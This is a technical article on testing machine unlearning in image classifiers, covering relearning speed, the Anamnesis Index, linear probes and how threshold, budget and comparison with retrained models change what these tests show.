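# Relearning speed and linear probes as tests for residual information after machine unlearning

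## What counts as information left behind after unlearning?

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen data from a model already trained on it. Much of the demand comes from law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which a person may exercise after a company has trained a model on their data. Copyright disputes and mislabelled training examples create the same need. Retraining from scratch without the data meets this need, but for a large model it costs too much to repeat at every request. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper procedures that adjust the trained model.

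The tester then has to check whether the adjustment worked. Two of the available tests measure more than the model's answers. In the relearning speed test, the tester trains the adjusted model briefly on the deleted data and measures how fast its performance on them returns. In the linear probe test, the tester trains a simple classifier to read the deleted labels from the model's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers compute for an input. Whether a fast recovery or a successful probe proves that the data are still in the model in some form depends on what counts as information left behind, and on how a model that never saw the data would do on the same test.

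### The models to compare

The forget set, D_f, is the data to remove, and the retain set, D_r, is the rest of the training data D. Training on all of D gives the original model, and an unlearning procedure turns the original model into the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on D_r alone. It serves as the standard for forgetting because its training never included D_f.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, base their definition of machine unlearning on this standard. A procedure is exact if, for every training set and every forget set, the unlearned model has the same probability distribution over weights as the retrained model. It is approximate if a chosen distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance. The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the examples differ from run to run, so retraining can produce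 many different models. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore retrain ten models with different random seeds and check whether an unlearned model falls outside the variation among them. They treat falling outside as a sign of inconsistency with retraining, but they don't treat falling inside as certification.

In class unlearning, the forget set holds every example of one or more classes, such as every picture of a dog. In example unlearning, it holds particular pictures, while others of the same class stay in the training data. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tests both on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with either one whole class or a hundred of its images as the forget set. The right result differs sharply between the two. A model retrained without the class never gives its label,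 so it errs on 100% of the forget set. A model retrained without the hundred images errs on only 19.3% of them, because it has seen thousands of others like them. A procedure that raised the error on those hundred images to 100% would make the model do far worse on them than if it had never seen them.

### Hiding a class

Low accuracy on the forget set is the usual evidence that unlearning succeeded, and a trivial trick can produce it. The final layer of a classifier holds one row of weights for each class. Each row turns the features, which are the activations of the last hidden layer, into a score for its class, and the model outputs the class with the highest score. Golatkar and colleagues included a baseline called hiding, which deletes the row of the class to forget. (Their appendix describes the step a little differently, as filling the row with random numbers.) Nothing else in the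 network changes. Their errors on CIFAR-10, averaged over three random seeds, were these:

| Forget set | Error measured on | Retrained model | Hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | Test set | 21.1% | 21.0% |
| Whole class | Forget set | 100% | 100% |
| Whole class | Retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 images | Test set | 14.6% | 21.0% |
| 100 images | Forget set | 19.3% | 100% |
| 100 images | Retain set | 0.0% | 9.9% |

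When the forget set is a whole class, these three measures cannot distinguish hiding the class from retraining without it. After hiding, the network still has every feature it used to recognise the class, and restoring the old row recovers the original model. When the forget set is only a hundred images from one class, hiding can be detected from the errors, because the network also misclassifies the rest of that class, which is about a tenth of the retain set.

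An even smaller change can bring a model's accuracy on a class to zero. The score of class k for an input x is z_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k, where φ(x) is the features, w_k is the row of weights for that class, and b_k is its bias, a single number added to the class's score for every input. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, subtracted 15 from the bias of one CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy on that class fell from 93.20% to 0.00%, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.53% to 96.14% because the model could no longer mistake their images for that class. Zheng and colleagues also explain why retraining from scratch without the class gives zero accuracy on it. Under the usual training loss, each step raises the bias of the correct class and lowers the biases of all the others. A class that is absent from the training data is never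 the correct one, so its bias only goes down.

More elaborate measures of a model's outputs can also miss information left inside it. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) froze all of a network except its final layer. They then trained that layer for 6.2 seconds to copy the original model's scores, with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. The result came closer to the retrained model than five published unlearning methods did on membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It also ranked second on a measure of distance between the two models' outputs. Yong and colleagues prove more generally that an unlearned model can match the retrained model's output on every training example while its internal activations follow a different distribution.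 The theorem shows only that this is possible, and the different distribution need not carry anything about the forget set. For example, the activations could differ only by a change of coordinates that the final layer undoes.

### Only the additional information counts

If outputs settle so little, one might demand that nobody can learn anything at all about the forget set from the unlearned model. No procedure could meet that demand. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a dataset of faces: anyone can infer that the images in the forget set probably show two eyes, without having seen them and without looking at the model. They therefore count only the additional information, the part that the model's weights give away and the retain set alone would not. This is residual information. Their condition for its absence is

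KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

Here w denotes the trained weights, and S is the unlearning procedure, which alters them. The readout f is any quantity computed from the weights to learn about the forget set, such as the error on that set. P(f(S(w)) | D) is the distribution of the readout over random training runs on all the data, each followed by unlearning. P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) is its distribution over runs on the retain set alone. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/q) when outcomes follow p. It is zero exactly when p and q are the same distribution.

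S₀ is a second procedure, which acts on the retrained model and may not depend on the forget set. In the simplest case it does nothing, and the condition requires the readout to have the same distribution for unlearned models as for retrained ones. Other choices of S₀ are useful because an unlearning procedure can leave marks unrelated to the data. Suppose it always wrote the same number into a spare weight, whatever it had to forget. The weights would then differ from those of any retrained model, but the number would contain no information about the forget set, and an S₀ that wrote the same number would bring the divergence back to zero. S₀ may not depend on the forget set because otherwise S could leave the original model unchanged while S₀ trained a new model on all of D, and the condition would hold with nothing forgotten.

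Overwriting all the weights with a constant would also satisfy the condition, but it would make the model useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore look for a procedure that minimises the sum of the loss on the retain set and a multiple of the divergence.

With the retain set held fixed, they prove an inequality that links divergence to information in the ordinary sense. Let Y be any attribute of the forget set, such as the label of a deleted image. The mutual information between Y and the readout, which measures how much the readout reduces uncertainty about Y, is at most the average divergence. So zero divergence means that the readout reveals nothing further about the forget set. The converse is false because, as in the example of the fixed number, a readout can differ between unlearned and retrained models for reasons other than retained data. Experimenters nearly always compare with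 a plain retrained model, which amounts to an S₀ that does nothing, so they can mistake damage from the procedure for memory. But the damage can also be informative. Zheng and colleagues produce an abnormally low bias in the final layer, and anyone who inspects that layer can infer which class the owner wanted to forget.

### From one readout to all of them

An owner who wants to be safe cannot know which readout an attacker will choose. Lemma 1 of Golatkar and colleagues deals with this. For any f,

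KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) )

The right-hand side compares the distributions of the weights themselves. If these match, the distributions of every readout match too, including readouts nobody has thought of yet. The proof sorts all possible weights into bins, one for each value of f. The readout shows only which bin the weights fall in, and merging outcomes into bins never increases the divergence between two distributions.

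A readout can remove the difference between unlearned and retrained models entirely. For example, a model's weights might have only four possible settings, a, b, c and d. Unlearned models have setting a or c, each half the time, and retrained models have b or d, each half the time. A readout that returns 0 for a and b and 1 for c and d gives the same even split for both groups, although no unlearned model has the same weights as a retrained one. In the hiding baseline, error on the forget set is a readout of this kind. Finding no difference on one readout therefore doesn't show whether another would find one.

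Comparing the weights directly would be best, but nobody can compute the distribution of a deep network's weights. Golatkar and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the divergence for their own two procedures, which add noise to the weights. For the CIFAR-10 class, the bounds were about 371,500 and 458,100 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so even the smaller bound allows some 74 nats per image, while a label with ten possible values carries at most 2.3. The true amount may be far lower, but the bound is too loose to certify much. They concede another drawback, which is that the definition guards against an attacker who knows the whole training procedure and has unlimited computing power, enough even to simulate every possible training run. In practice, the remaining option is to pick particular readouts and compare them with the retrained model's.

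### Relearning and probing as readouts

Relearn time is a readout because it is a number the tester computes from the weights, though indirectly. Starting from w, the tester trains the model on data that include the forget set and records how many steps or epochs (passes through the data) it takes for the loss or accuracy on the forget set to reach a fixed level. Golatkar and colleagues introduced it alongside the error rates to detect information that has been hidden rather than removed. They reason that if a model quickly recovers good accuracy, information about the forgotten data "is likely still present in the weights".

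To use a linear probe, the tester runs labelled examples through the frozen model, collects the activations at some layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from them. The test measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. The probe bypasses the network's final layer, so deleting a row there cannot change the probe's accuracy. After class unlearning, the label is usually the forgotten class, but it can also be membership in the forget set.

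In both tests, the model or the probe learns from labelled examples supplied by the tester. Some of the success may come from those examples and from features that any decent model has. The definition allows for this by applying the same f to the unlearned and retrained models, so that only the excess over the retrained model matters. A retrained model that never saw the forgotten data may still have learned useful features from related data. The networks that Golatkar and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, including the retrained ones, had been pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a related collection with a hundred classes, so the retrained models already had plenty of visual features before training on CIFAR-10.

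Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, define residual information by comparing only the original and unlearned models, without a retrained one. Their "residual knowledge" is the information about a label that the activations of both models share. In their experiments, the label is membership in the forget set. An auditor can estimate this information without retraining anything, which is an advantage with large language models. Suppose, however, that the forget set is a novel and the comparison texts are news reports. Any competent language model, including one retrained without the novel, can distinguish the two by style. That ability is residual knowledge under Goel and colleagues' definition but not under that of Golatkar and colleagues.

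### Undoing the influence of data, or removing a concept

The retrained model is the right standard for only some purposes. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates this with a model that classifies shapes. The forget set holds two circles and a star. Many other circles but few other stars stay in the training data, so a model retrained without the three shapes still gets the two circles right but gets the star wrong. If the owners of those three images have withdrawn consent, this is the result to aim for. The model would have learned about circles from the remaining ones anyway, so the two deleted circles had no influence left to undo.

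Now suppose the three shapes are samples of something dangerous, and the developer wants the model to lose the concepts of circle and star altogether. The same retrained model then fails because it still recognises circles. The proper reference is a model retrained without any circles or stars, including those outside the forget set. An unlearned model that relearned circles as fast as the first retrained model would pass a test of data deletion but not one of concept removal.

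Triantafillou and colleagues call the deletion of data "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of a concept. Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a specified dataset and would give other names to efforts to change a model's behavior, such as stopping it from helping with bombs. Both groups agree that each claim needs its own reference for comparison. In class unlearning, the two references are the same because the forget set contains every training example of the class, which is one reason class unlearning is a convenient test bed. With language models, the references usually differ. The forget set is often only a sample of some kind of knowledge, and it may not even have been part of the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues note that for a general capability, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural subset of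 the data to leave out, and so no retrained model to compare with.

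## How is relearning speed measured?

To measure relearn time, the tester fine-tunes a model, which means training it further, usually briefly, from its existing weights, and counts the steps or epochs. The count depends on the model, but also on many of the tester's choices, some of which can reverse the result.

### From a model to a number

The tester first chooses the fine-tuning settings: the training examples, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate (which scales those changes), the batch size, and the budget (the maximum number of steps). The tester also picks a set of evaluation examples, a measure such as loss or accuracy, and a threshold for that measure. These choices are best made before the first run, because a threshold picked afterwards can favour one method over another.

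Next, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model and the retrained model on the same examples in the same order. In class unlearning, the retrained model needs an output for the forgotten class even though it has never seen an example of it, since otherwise it could not learn the class at all. After every step or epoch, the tester measures the loss or accuracy on the evaluation set, which gives a learning curve for each model. The relearn time is the first point at which the curve crosses the threshold:

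r(w) = min { t ≤ B : L(w_t; E) ≤ τ }, with w_0 = w

Here w is the model's weights before fine-tuning, w_t is the weights after t steps, B is the budget, E is the evaluation set, L is the loss on E, and τ is the threshold. If accuracy is used instead of loss, the second inequality is reversed. If the curve doesn't cross the threshold within B steps, r(w) is undefined, and the tester knows only that relearning would take longer.

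Golatkar and colleagues trained each model on all of D, including the forget set, for 50 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. They reported the first epoch at which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. They had trained the original model on CIFAR-10 with the same learning rate and number of epochs, so relearning repeated the original training from a different starting point. Later studies often fine-tune on only the forget set or a few examples from it. Some have measured relearning time in seconds, which depends on the machine and, according to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), gives little information about how the learning proceeds.

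### The Anamnesis Index

A relearn time of twelve epochs means nothing until one knows how long the retrained model takes. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, combined the two times into one number, the Anamnesis Index (anamnesis means recollection). Two surveys, *Machine Unlearning* (2024) and *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* (2024), give it as

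AIN = r_t(M_u, M_orig, α) / r_t(M_s, M_orig, α)

M_u is the unlearned model, M_s the retrained model, and M_orig the original model. The function r_t gives the relearn time, which is how long a model takes to bring its accuracy on the forget set within α% of the original model's accuracy.

An index near 1 means the unlearned model relearns about as fast as the retrained one, which is the desired result. A value well below 1 suggests that some information remains. A value well above 1 suggests that unlearning changed the weights so much that the model now learns the forget set more slowly than a model never trained on it. Such a change could draw an attacker's attention to the data.

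*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) instead lists relearn time among the common measures of forgetting and treats higher values as better. Golatkar and colleagues describe the ideal relearn time as slow, but they also want every readout to be closer to the retrained model's than to the original's. Only the comparison with the retrained model fits the definition of residual information. If higher were always better, a procedure that wrecked the network's features would score well, because it would also make relearning very slow.

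The index includes the margin α because, as Chundawat and colleagues observed, an unlearned model may regain much of its accuracy quickly but take very long to regain the rest. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 90% accuracy on the forget set after 2 epochs but 98% only after 30, while the retrained model reaches 90% after 10 epochs and 98% after 20. The index is 1.5 with the threshold at 98%, which suggests that the unlearned model has forgotten too much, but 0.2 with the threshold at 90%, which suggests that it has forgotten very little. Because the curves cross, no single threshold can summarise them, and publishing both curves gives readers more information than publishing the ratio.

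Papers also differ on what α means. *CovarNav* (2023), which introduces another unlearning method, describes r_t as the time to reach α% of the original accuracy and sets α = 0.1, following Chundawat and colleagues. Taken literally, this sets the threshold at 0.1% of the original accuracy, which is almost zero. If α = 0.1 is instead a fraction, meaning a 10% margin, an original accuracy of 98.65% gives a threshold of about 88.8%. If it means a 0.1% margin, the threshold is about 98.55%. The early jump in accuracy counts under the 10% margin but may not count under the 0.1% margin, so a reported index is hard to interpret without the threshold.

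Chundawat and colleagues designed the index for "zero-shot" unlearning, in which the procedure has no access to training data. However, the tester needs the forget set to fine-tune on and the retain set to train M_s. A company that has lost its training data could therefore unlearn by their methods but could not check the result with their index.

### Similar errors, different relearn times

The first relearning results came from Golatkar and colleagues, who compared their two noise-adding procedures with several simpler ones. The negative gradient method trains the original model for ten more epochs but reverses the gradient for the forget set, so that each step makes the model worse on it. The random labels method shuffles the labels of the forget set and continues training. The errors after forgetting one CIFAR-10 class were these:

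| Procedure | Test set | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Negative gradient | 20.2% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Random labels | 20.7% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| Fisher noise | 23.7% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Variational noise | 22.8% | 100% | 2.3% |

Negative gradient matches retraining most closely on error rates alone, followed closely by random labels. The same held for a second network architecture and for a set of celebrity faces, where error rates on the forgotten class were at least 99.7% with negative gradient and about 90% or more with random labels.

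The methods ranked differently by relearn time. After negative gradient or random labels, the models quickly returned to perfect performance on the class. After either noise procedure, relearning took longer, closer to the time the retrained model needed. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that the simpler methods had removed very little information from the weights. However, damage to the network may explain part of the delay after the noise procedures. These procedures left the model with errors on 2 to 3% of the retain set, while the retrained model made none, and a network with disturbed features could be slow to learn any class.

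The relearning test mattered less when the forget set was a hundred images, because the error rates already showed that negative gradient and random labels had failed. Both methods left the error on the CIFAR-10 forget set at 0.0%, compared with 19.3% for the retrained model.

All these networks, including the retrained ones, were pretrained on related images, so the comparison treats unlearned and retrained models alike. For the ten celebrities, the pretraining images were photographs of a hundred others. But this pretraining can help a retrained model learn a new class faster than one that started from random weights. The relearn times and the size of the gap between unlearned and retrained models therefore apply only to networks with similar pretraining.

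### The threshold

One possible threshold for relearning is the original model's loss on the forget set, since a model that returns to it has regained what unlearning took away. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used this threshold, but models from most unlearning methods reached it within one epoch, so the test could not rank the methods. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model scored 87.97% on the forget set, and the retrained model still scored 82.67%, almost the same as on the test set. As is usual in example unlearning, the retrained model could already classify most of the forgotten images. Recovery was probably fast because the loss had to fall only slightly to reach the threshold.

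Zhang and colleagues then manually chose a threshold small enough to separate the methods. The table gives the resulting relearn times in epochs, with the ratio to the retrained model's time in brackets. These ratios, calculated here from their figures, resemble the Anamnesis Index but use a loss threshold. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, and SVHN is one of house numbers. Certified unlearning, Zhang and colleagues' own method, estimates the retrained model's weights and adds enough noise to cover the estimate's error. L-CODEC updates only a selected part of the weights.

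| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 17 (0.68) | 14 (0.82) | 7 (1.00) |
| Negative gradient | 21 (0.84) | 17 (1.00) | 9 (1.29) |
| Fisher noise | 21 (0.84) | 14 (0.82) | 9 (1.29) |
| L-CODEC | 20 (0.80) | 14 (0.82) | 7 (1.00) |
| Certified unlearning | 24 (0.96) | 25 (1.47) | 9 (1.29) |

Zhang and colleagues treat a shorter relearn time as a sign of more retained information, and they conclude that their method, certified unlearning, removes information better than the others. On MNIST, the results support this conclusion whether the methods are judged by longest relearn time or by closeness to the retrained model's relearn time. On CIFAR-10, the two criteria favor different methods. Certified unlearning has the longest relearn time, but it is also the furthest from the retrained model's, which negative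 gradient matches exactly. On SVHN, every relearn time is either 7 or 9 epochs. Zhang and colleagues ran three random seeds but don't report how much the relearn times varied, so a difference of two epochs may be chance.

The lower threshold also changes what the test measures. To reach a loss below the original model's, a model has to fit the forgotten examples more closely than the original did. Much of the relearn time is then new learning, and a difference between two methods may depend little on how much information each one left in the model.

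A simple case shows how much the threshold can matter. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature λ and learning rate η, the loss after t steps is L_t = L_0(1 − ηλ)^(2t). When ηλ is small, the time to reach τ is approximately

r ≈ ln(L_0/τ) / (2ηλ)

Suppose the unlearned model starts at a loss of 1 and the retrained model at 4, with the same curvature. The ratio of their relearn times is ln(1/τ) / ln(4/τ), which is 0.33 at τ = 0.5 and 0.77 at τ = 0.01. The ratio changes only because of the threshold. With the stricter threshold, both models spend most of their time reducing the loss from 1 to τ, so the unlearned model's lower starting loss saves a smaller fraction of the relearn time.

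### The learning rate

The learning rate η cancels out of that ratio, because halving it doubles both relearn times. This is a good reason to report a ratio, but the cancellation can fail even in the simple case. At a high enough learning rate, both models cross the threshold during the first epoch, and a tester who records the loss once per epoch gets a relearn time of one epoch for both. Counting steps instead of epochs avoids this.

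In a deep network, the curvature differs across directions and changes during training, so the learning rate need not cancel. Large steps may overwrite the surviving features the tester wants to detect, while small steps may leave even a well-preserved class below the threshold when the budget runs out. Golatkar and colleagues used a single rate for all their relearning runs, but a ranking of methods is stronger evidence if it holds at several rates.

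### The examples shown and the examples tested

The number of steps in an epoch depends on how much data the tester uses for fine-tuning. With batches of 128 images, one epoch takes 391 steps on the full CIFAR-10 training set and 40 steps on a single forgotten class of 5,000 images. If the tester uses only five images in one batch, an epoch is a single step. Epoch counts are therefore not comparable between experiments that use different amounts of fine-tuning data.

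The mix of examples also matters. When the tester shows only the forgotten class, the model can fit every example by giving the same answer to every input. Zheng and colleagues made a model stop choosing a class by lowering that class's bias. Raising the bias far enough would make the model choose that class for every input, so accuracy on the forget set would be 100% even though the model could no longer tell classes apart. Showing all of D, as Golatkar and colleagues did, prevents this because a model that gave one answer to every input would get the other classes wrong. A tester who shows only the forgotten class should also record accuracy on the retained classes at the moment of recovery.

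The result also depends on which images the tester uses to measure accuracy. A model trained repeatedly on five images can memorise them even if it was never trained on their class before, so accuracy on those images would rise quickly for both the unlearned and the retrained model. In class unlearning, accuracy on unseen images of the forgotten class is more informative, because it shows whether the model can recognise the class in general. In example unlearning, unseen images of the same class don't help much, because the retrained model can recognise them before relearning begins. The tester then has to measure accuracy on the forgotten examples themselves and use the retrained model as a baseline for how fast accuracy rises through memorisation alone.

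### Relearning a class from five images

Yong and colleagues took CIFAR-10 models that no longer recognised one class, fine-tuned them on five images from the forget set, and counted the epochs until accuracy on test images of that class reached 90%. The networks had been pretrained on CIFAR-100, as in the work of Golatkar and colleagues. For comparison, they also fine-tuned retrained models on the same five images.

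The test covered four unlearning methods. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data. POUR-D works on the features of the last hidden layer as well as on the outputs. SCRUB trains the model to produce different outputs from the original model on the forget set and similar outputs elsewhere. Amnesiac trains the model on the forget set with random labels. Before relearning, all four had an accuracy of 0.02% or less on the forget set and about 97% or more on the retain set.

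| Model | Runs that recovered | Epoch of recovery | Test accuracy on retained classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

Seven of the ten retrained models correctly labeled at least 90% of the forgotten class's unseen test images after seeing only five examples of the class. Without this reference, a tester might have taken any recovery from five images as proof that the model still contained information about the class. The retrained models' accuracy on the other nine classes fell to between 36 and 58%, so some of their success on the forgotten class probably came from applying its label to too many images.

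SSD shows the clearest case of faster relearning. All three SSD runs recovered before any retrained model did, and the models still classified about four in five images of the other classes correctly, so their early recovery can't come from predicting the same class for every image. The comparison of retained accuracy is slightly uneven because the retrained models had trained longer on a single class by the time they recovered. Still, SSD differs from retraining on this measure in the direction that residual information would produce.

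Two of POUR-D's three runs recovered even sooner, at epochs 15 and 16, but the third did not recover, so the evidence for it is mixed. POUR-D kept a similar accuracy on the other classes.

SCRUB recovered fastest, but its result is the hardest to use. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was 0%, whereas random guessing would get some images right. The obvious explanation is that SCRUB's models came to label every image as the forgotten class, which would meet the 90% threshold without any recognition of the class. SCRUB's features may still contain information about the class, but recovery at epoch 4 or 5 doesn't show that they do. Yong and colleagues also use SCRUB to argue that recovery speed should be judged together with the remaining accuracy.

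None of the three Amnesiac runs reached the threshold, whereas seven of the ten retrained models did. Amnesiac therefore seems to have made the model unusually slow to learn the class, even though the rule that higher is better would rank it first. Three runs are too few to be sure, since three of the retrained models also failed.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

The epochs in the table describe only the runs that recovered. Yong and colleagues point out that the ranges for SSD and POUR-D don't overlap with the range for the retrained models. This holds for every SSD run, but it holds for POUR-D only because the range leaves out the third run, which failed to recover. If all models had the same epoch limit, which Yong and colleagues do not state, it was at least 48, the latest epoch at which a retrained model recovered. In that case, the third POUR-D run was slower than all seven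 retrained models that recovered. A reader who saw only "15–16" would think POUR-D models reliably relearn three times as fast as retrained ones.

Leaving out failures also hides the effect of the budget. The figures below, worked out from the table above, show how many runs would have counted as recovered if the tester had stopped earlier.

| Model | By epoch 20 | By epoch 40 | By epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
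| Retrained | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| SSD | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With a budget of 20 epochs, SSD would have looked the same as retraining. With a budget of 40, no retrained model would have recovered, and the tester might have concluded that a model without the class cannot learn it from five images. The Anamnesis Index could not have been computed, because its denominator would have been unknown.

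A mean relearn time can't be calculated when some runs fail to recover, because their times are unknown. A median often can, if each failed run is counted as recovering after the budget ends. The median for the retrained models still lies between 44 and 48, because more than half of them had recovered by then. The median is between 25 and 35 for SSD, 16 for POUR-D, and beyond the budget for Amnesiac. These medians follow the order that Yong and colleagues report, though the result for POUR-D is less certain than their ranges imply. The share of runs recovered by each epoch, as in the table, is more informative than the median.

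### More than one retrained model

Many studies compare unlearned models with a single retrained model. Yong and colleagues used ten, so they could see how much relearning varies among models that have never seen the class. Three of the ten never recovered. If one of those three had been the only comparison, any recovery by an unlearned model would have seemed to exceed the baseline.

Ten retrained models is still a small comparison group. An eleventh would relearn faster than all the other ten by chance one time in eleven, so one fast run of an unlearned model is weak evidence that information remains. SSD's three runs were all faster than the ten retrained models, which would happen by chance only once in 286 times if the runs were independent. Three unlearned models made from the same original model would not be fully independent.

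Yong and colleagues made a more careful comparison, but of activations rather than relearn times. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is close to 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way relative to one another. Between pairs of retrained models, the score on the forget set ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. They resampled the ten models 10,000 times, rebuilt the range each time, and counted how often another model fell outside it. A held-out retrained model fell outside the range 0.09% of the time, while every unlearning method did so 100% of the time. The same approach would suit relearn times, provided that failed runs stay in the sample.

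Damage to the features is a plausible reason for Amnesiac's failure to relearn quickly. Its average similarity to the retrained models on the forget set was only 0.087, while SSD's was 0.603, so Amnesiac had evidently changed the features far more than retraining would have.

The ten retrained models took a total of 3,519 seconds to train, just under one hour, on a single A100 graphics processor. Retraining a small network therefore takes too little compute to justify using only one reference model. But the tester has to train a new group of models whenever the dataset, the architecture or the forget set changes, and Yong and colleagues acknowledge that even one retraining may take too much compute for the largest models.

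## Does fast relearning mean the information was retained?

In the five-image test by Yong and colleagues, models unlearned by selective synaptic dampening recovered the forgotten class sooner than any retrained model. Such a result could mean that unlearning left traces of the forget set in the weights, which fine-tuning then reused. It could also mean that the model would learn the data quickly even if it had never trained on them, either because it has good general features or because its weights lie where the loss on the forget set falls quickly.

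Golatkar and colleagues took fast relearning as a sign of retention when they introduced the test, and researchers who work on language models often do the same. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites several who attribute quick relearning to "latent information preserved in the parameter space". The idea is plausible because five pictures of dogs don't contain enough information to recognise a thousand other dogs, so a model that recognises them after seeing only those five must already have had the rest of the information.

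But the model may have learned the rest from the retain set. A network trained on pictures of cats and horses learns a good deal that applies to dogs, and most of the retrained models in the five-image test also learned to label the class that had been left out of their retraining. The knowledge may also come from the fine-tuning data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that if the retain and forget sets overlap in content, fine-tuning on retained data alone can give a model knowledge of a forget set it never trained on.

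How much a model would learn without any retained information varies with the data. *UNO* (2025), a paper on unlearning in image generators, fine-tuned unlearned and retrained models on 20 images of a forgotten class for 50 steps, then counted how often each model generated that class. Every unlearned model generated the class less often than the retrained model on MNIST, but more often on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The figures come from single runs.

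### A distant model that learns faster

The quadratic loss that showed the effect of the threshold also separates speed from closeness, if the two models differ in curvature. In this invented case, each model has a single weight at distance d from the value that minimises the loss on the forget set, and its starting loss is ½λd². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the time to bring the loss down to ε is

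t = ln(λd² / 2ε) / (2λ)

With ε = 0.01, a model at d = 0.5 with λ = 1 starts at a loss of 0.125 and needs 1.26 units of time. A model at d = 2 with λ = 4 starts at a loss of 8 and needs 0.84. The second model starts four times as far away and at 64 times the loss, but it reaches ε first because its distance shrinks four times as fast.

If the nearer model were the unlearned one and the distant model the retrained one, the ratio of their relearn times would be 1.5. A tester would conclude that nothing was left, even though the unlearned weight was much closer to the solution for the forgotten data. Measuring the distance between weights is a separate test, and so is checking whether a low-loss path connects two models.

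The curvature of the loss depends on the features. Suppose the weight w multiplies a feature φ to give the output wφ, and the loss is ½(wφ − y)² for a target y. The curvature with respect to w is then φ², so doubling φ quadruples the curvature. The relearn time would be the same whether the network learned that feature from the forget set or from other data. Relearning speed is therefore not a measure of distance or of retained information.

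Something similar happens in the final layer of a real classifier. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, analyse a single gradient step on that layer with the features held fixed. A step on example x_i with learning rate η changes the scores of another example x_j by

−η (φ(x_i) · φ(x_j)) g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores of x_i. The inner product φ(x_i) · φ(x_j) is large when the two images strongly activate the same features. If all pictures of dogs still have similar features, a gradient step on one of them raises the dog score of the others, so a few examples can restore the class.

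Two models can give the same outputs but have different inner products. For such a pair, Dolgova and colleagues prove that

Σ_i ‖F⁺_retr,i − F⁺_unl,i‖² / (η²‖g_i‖²) = ‖Φ_retr Φ_retrᵀ − Φ_unl Φ_unlᵀ‖²

F⁺_retr,i and F⁺_unl,i are the predictions of the retrained and unlearned models after one step on example i. Each matrix Φ has one row of features per example, so ΦΦᵀ contains the inner products between every pair of rows. The left side adds up how far the two models disagree after a step on each example in turn, and the right side measures how much their inner products differ. Models that agree on every example before relearning can therefore disagree after one step. The equation is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which model learns the forget set faster. The inner products may also differ for reasons unrelated to retained data.

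### Where the advantage came from

The two explanations can overlap. A network can store what it learned only in its weights, and a trace of the forget set may be only useful features or a starting point from which the loss falls quickly. A model's being easy to teach therefore doesn't rule out retention. Testing for retention also requires checking whether training on the retain set alone would have made the model equally easy to teach.

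If a model would relearn the forget set quickly even without having trained on it before, fast relearning is not a sign of residual information. But if the model relearns quickly only because it once trained on the forget set, then the forget set still affects it. This is residual influence, and it can exist even if nobody can read any fact about a forgotten example from the weights.

Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which the forget set influences the model by keeping it from learning a feature. Each example has two features that predict its label: a shortcut that is correct for all the data, and the product of two coordinates, which matches the label in the retain set and is reversed in the forget set. They scale the coordinates so that the product's contributions from the two sets cancel, and a model trained on all the data then learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without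 the forget set learns the product and makes negligible use of the shortcut. This holds however small the forget set is relative to the rest of the data.

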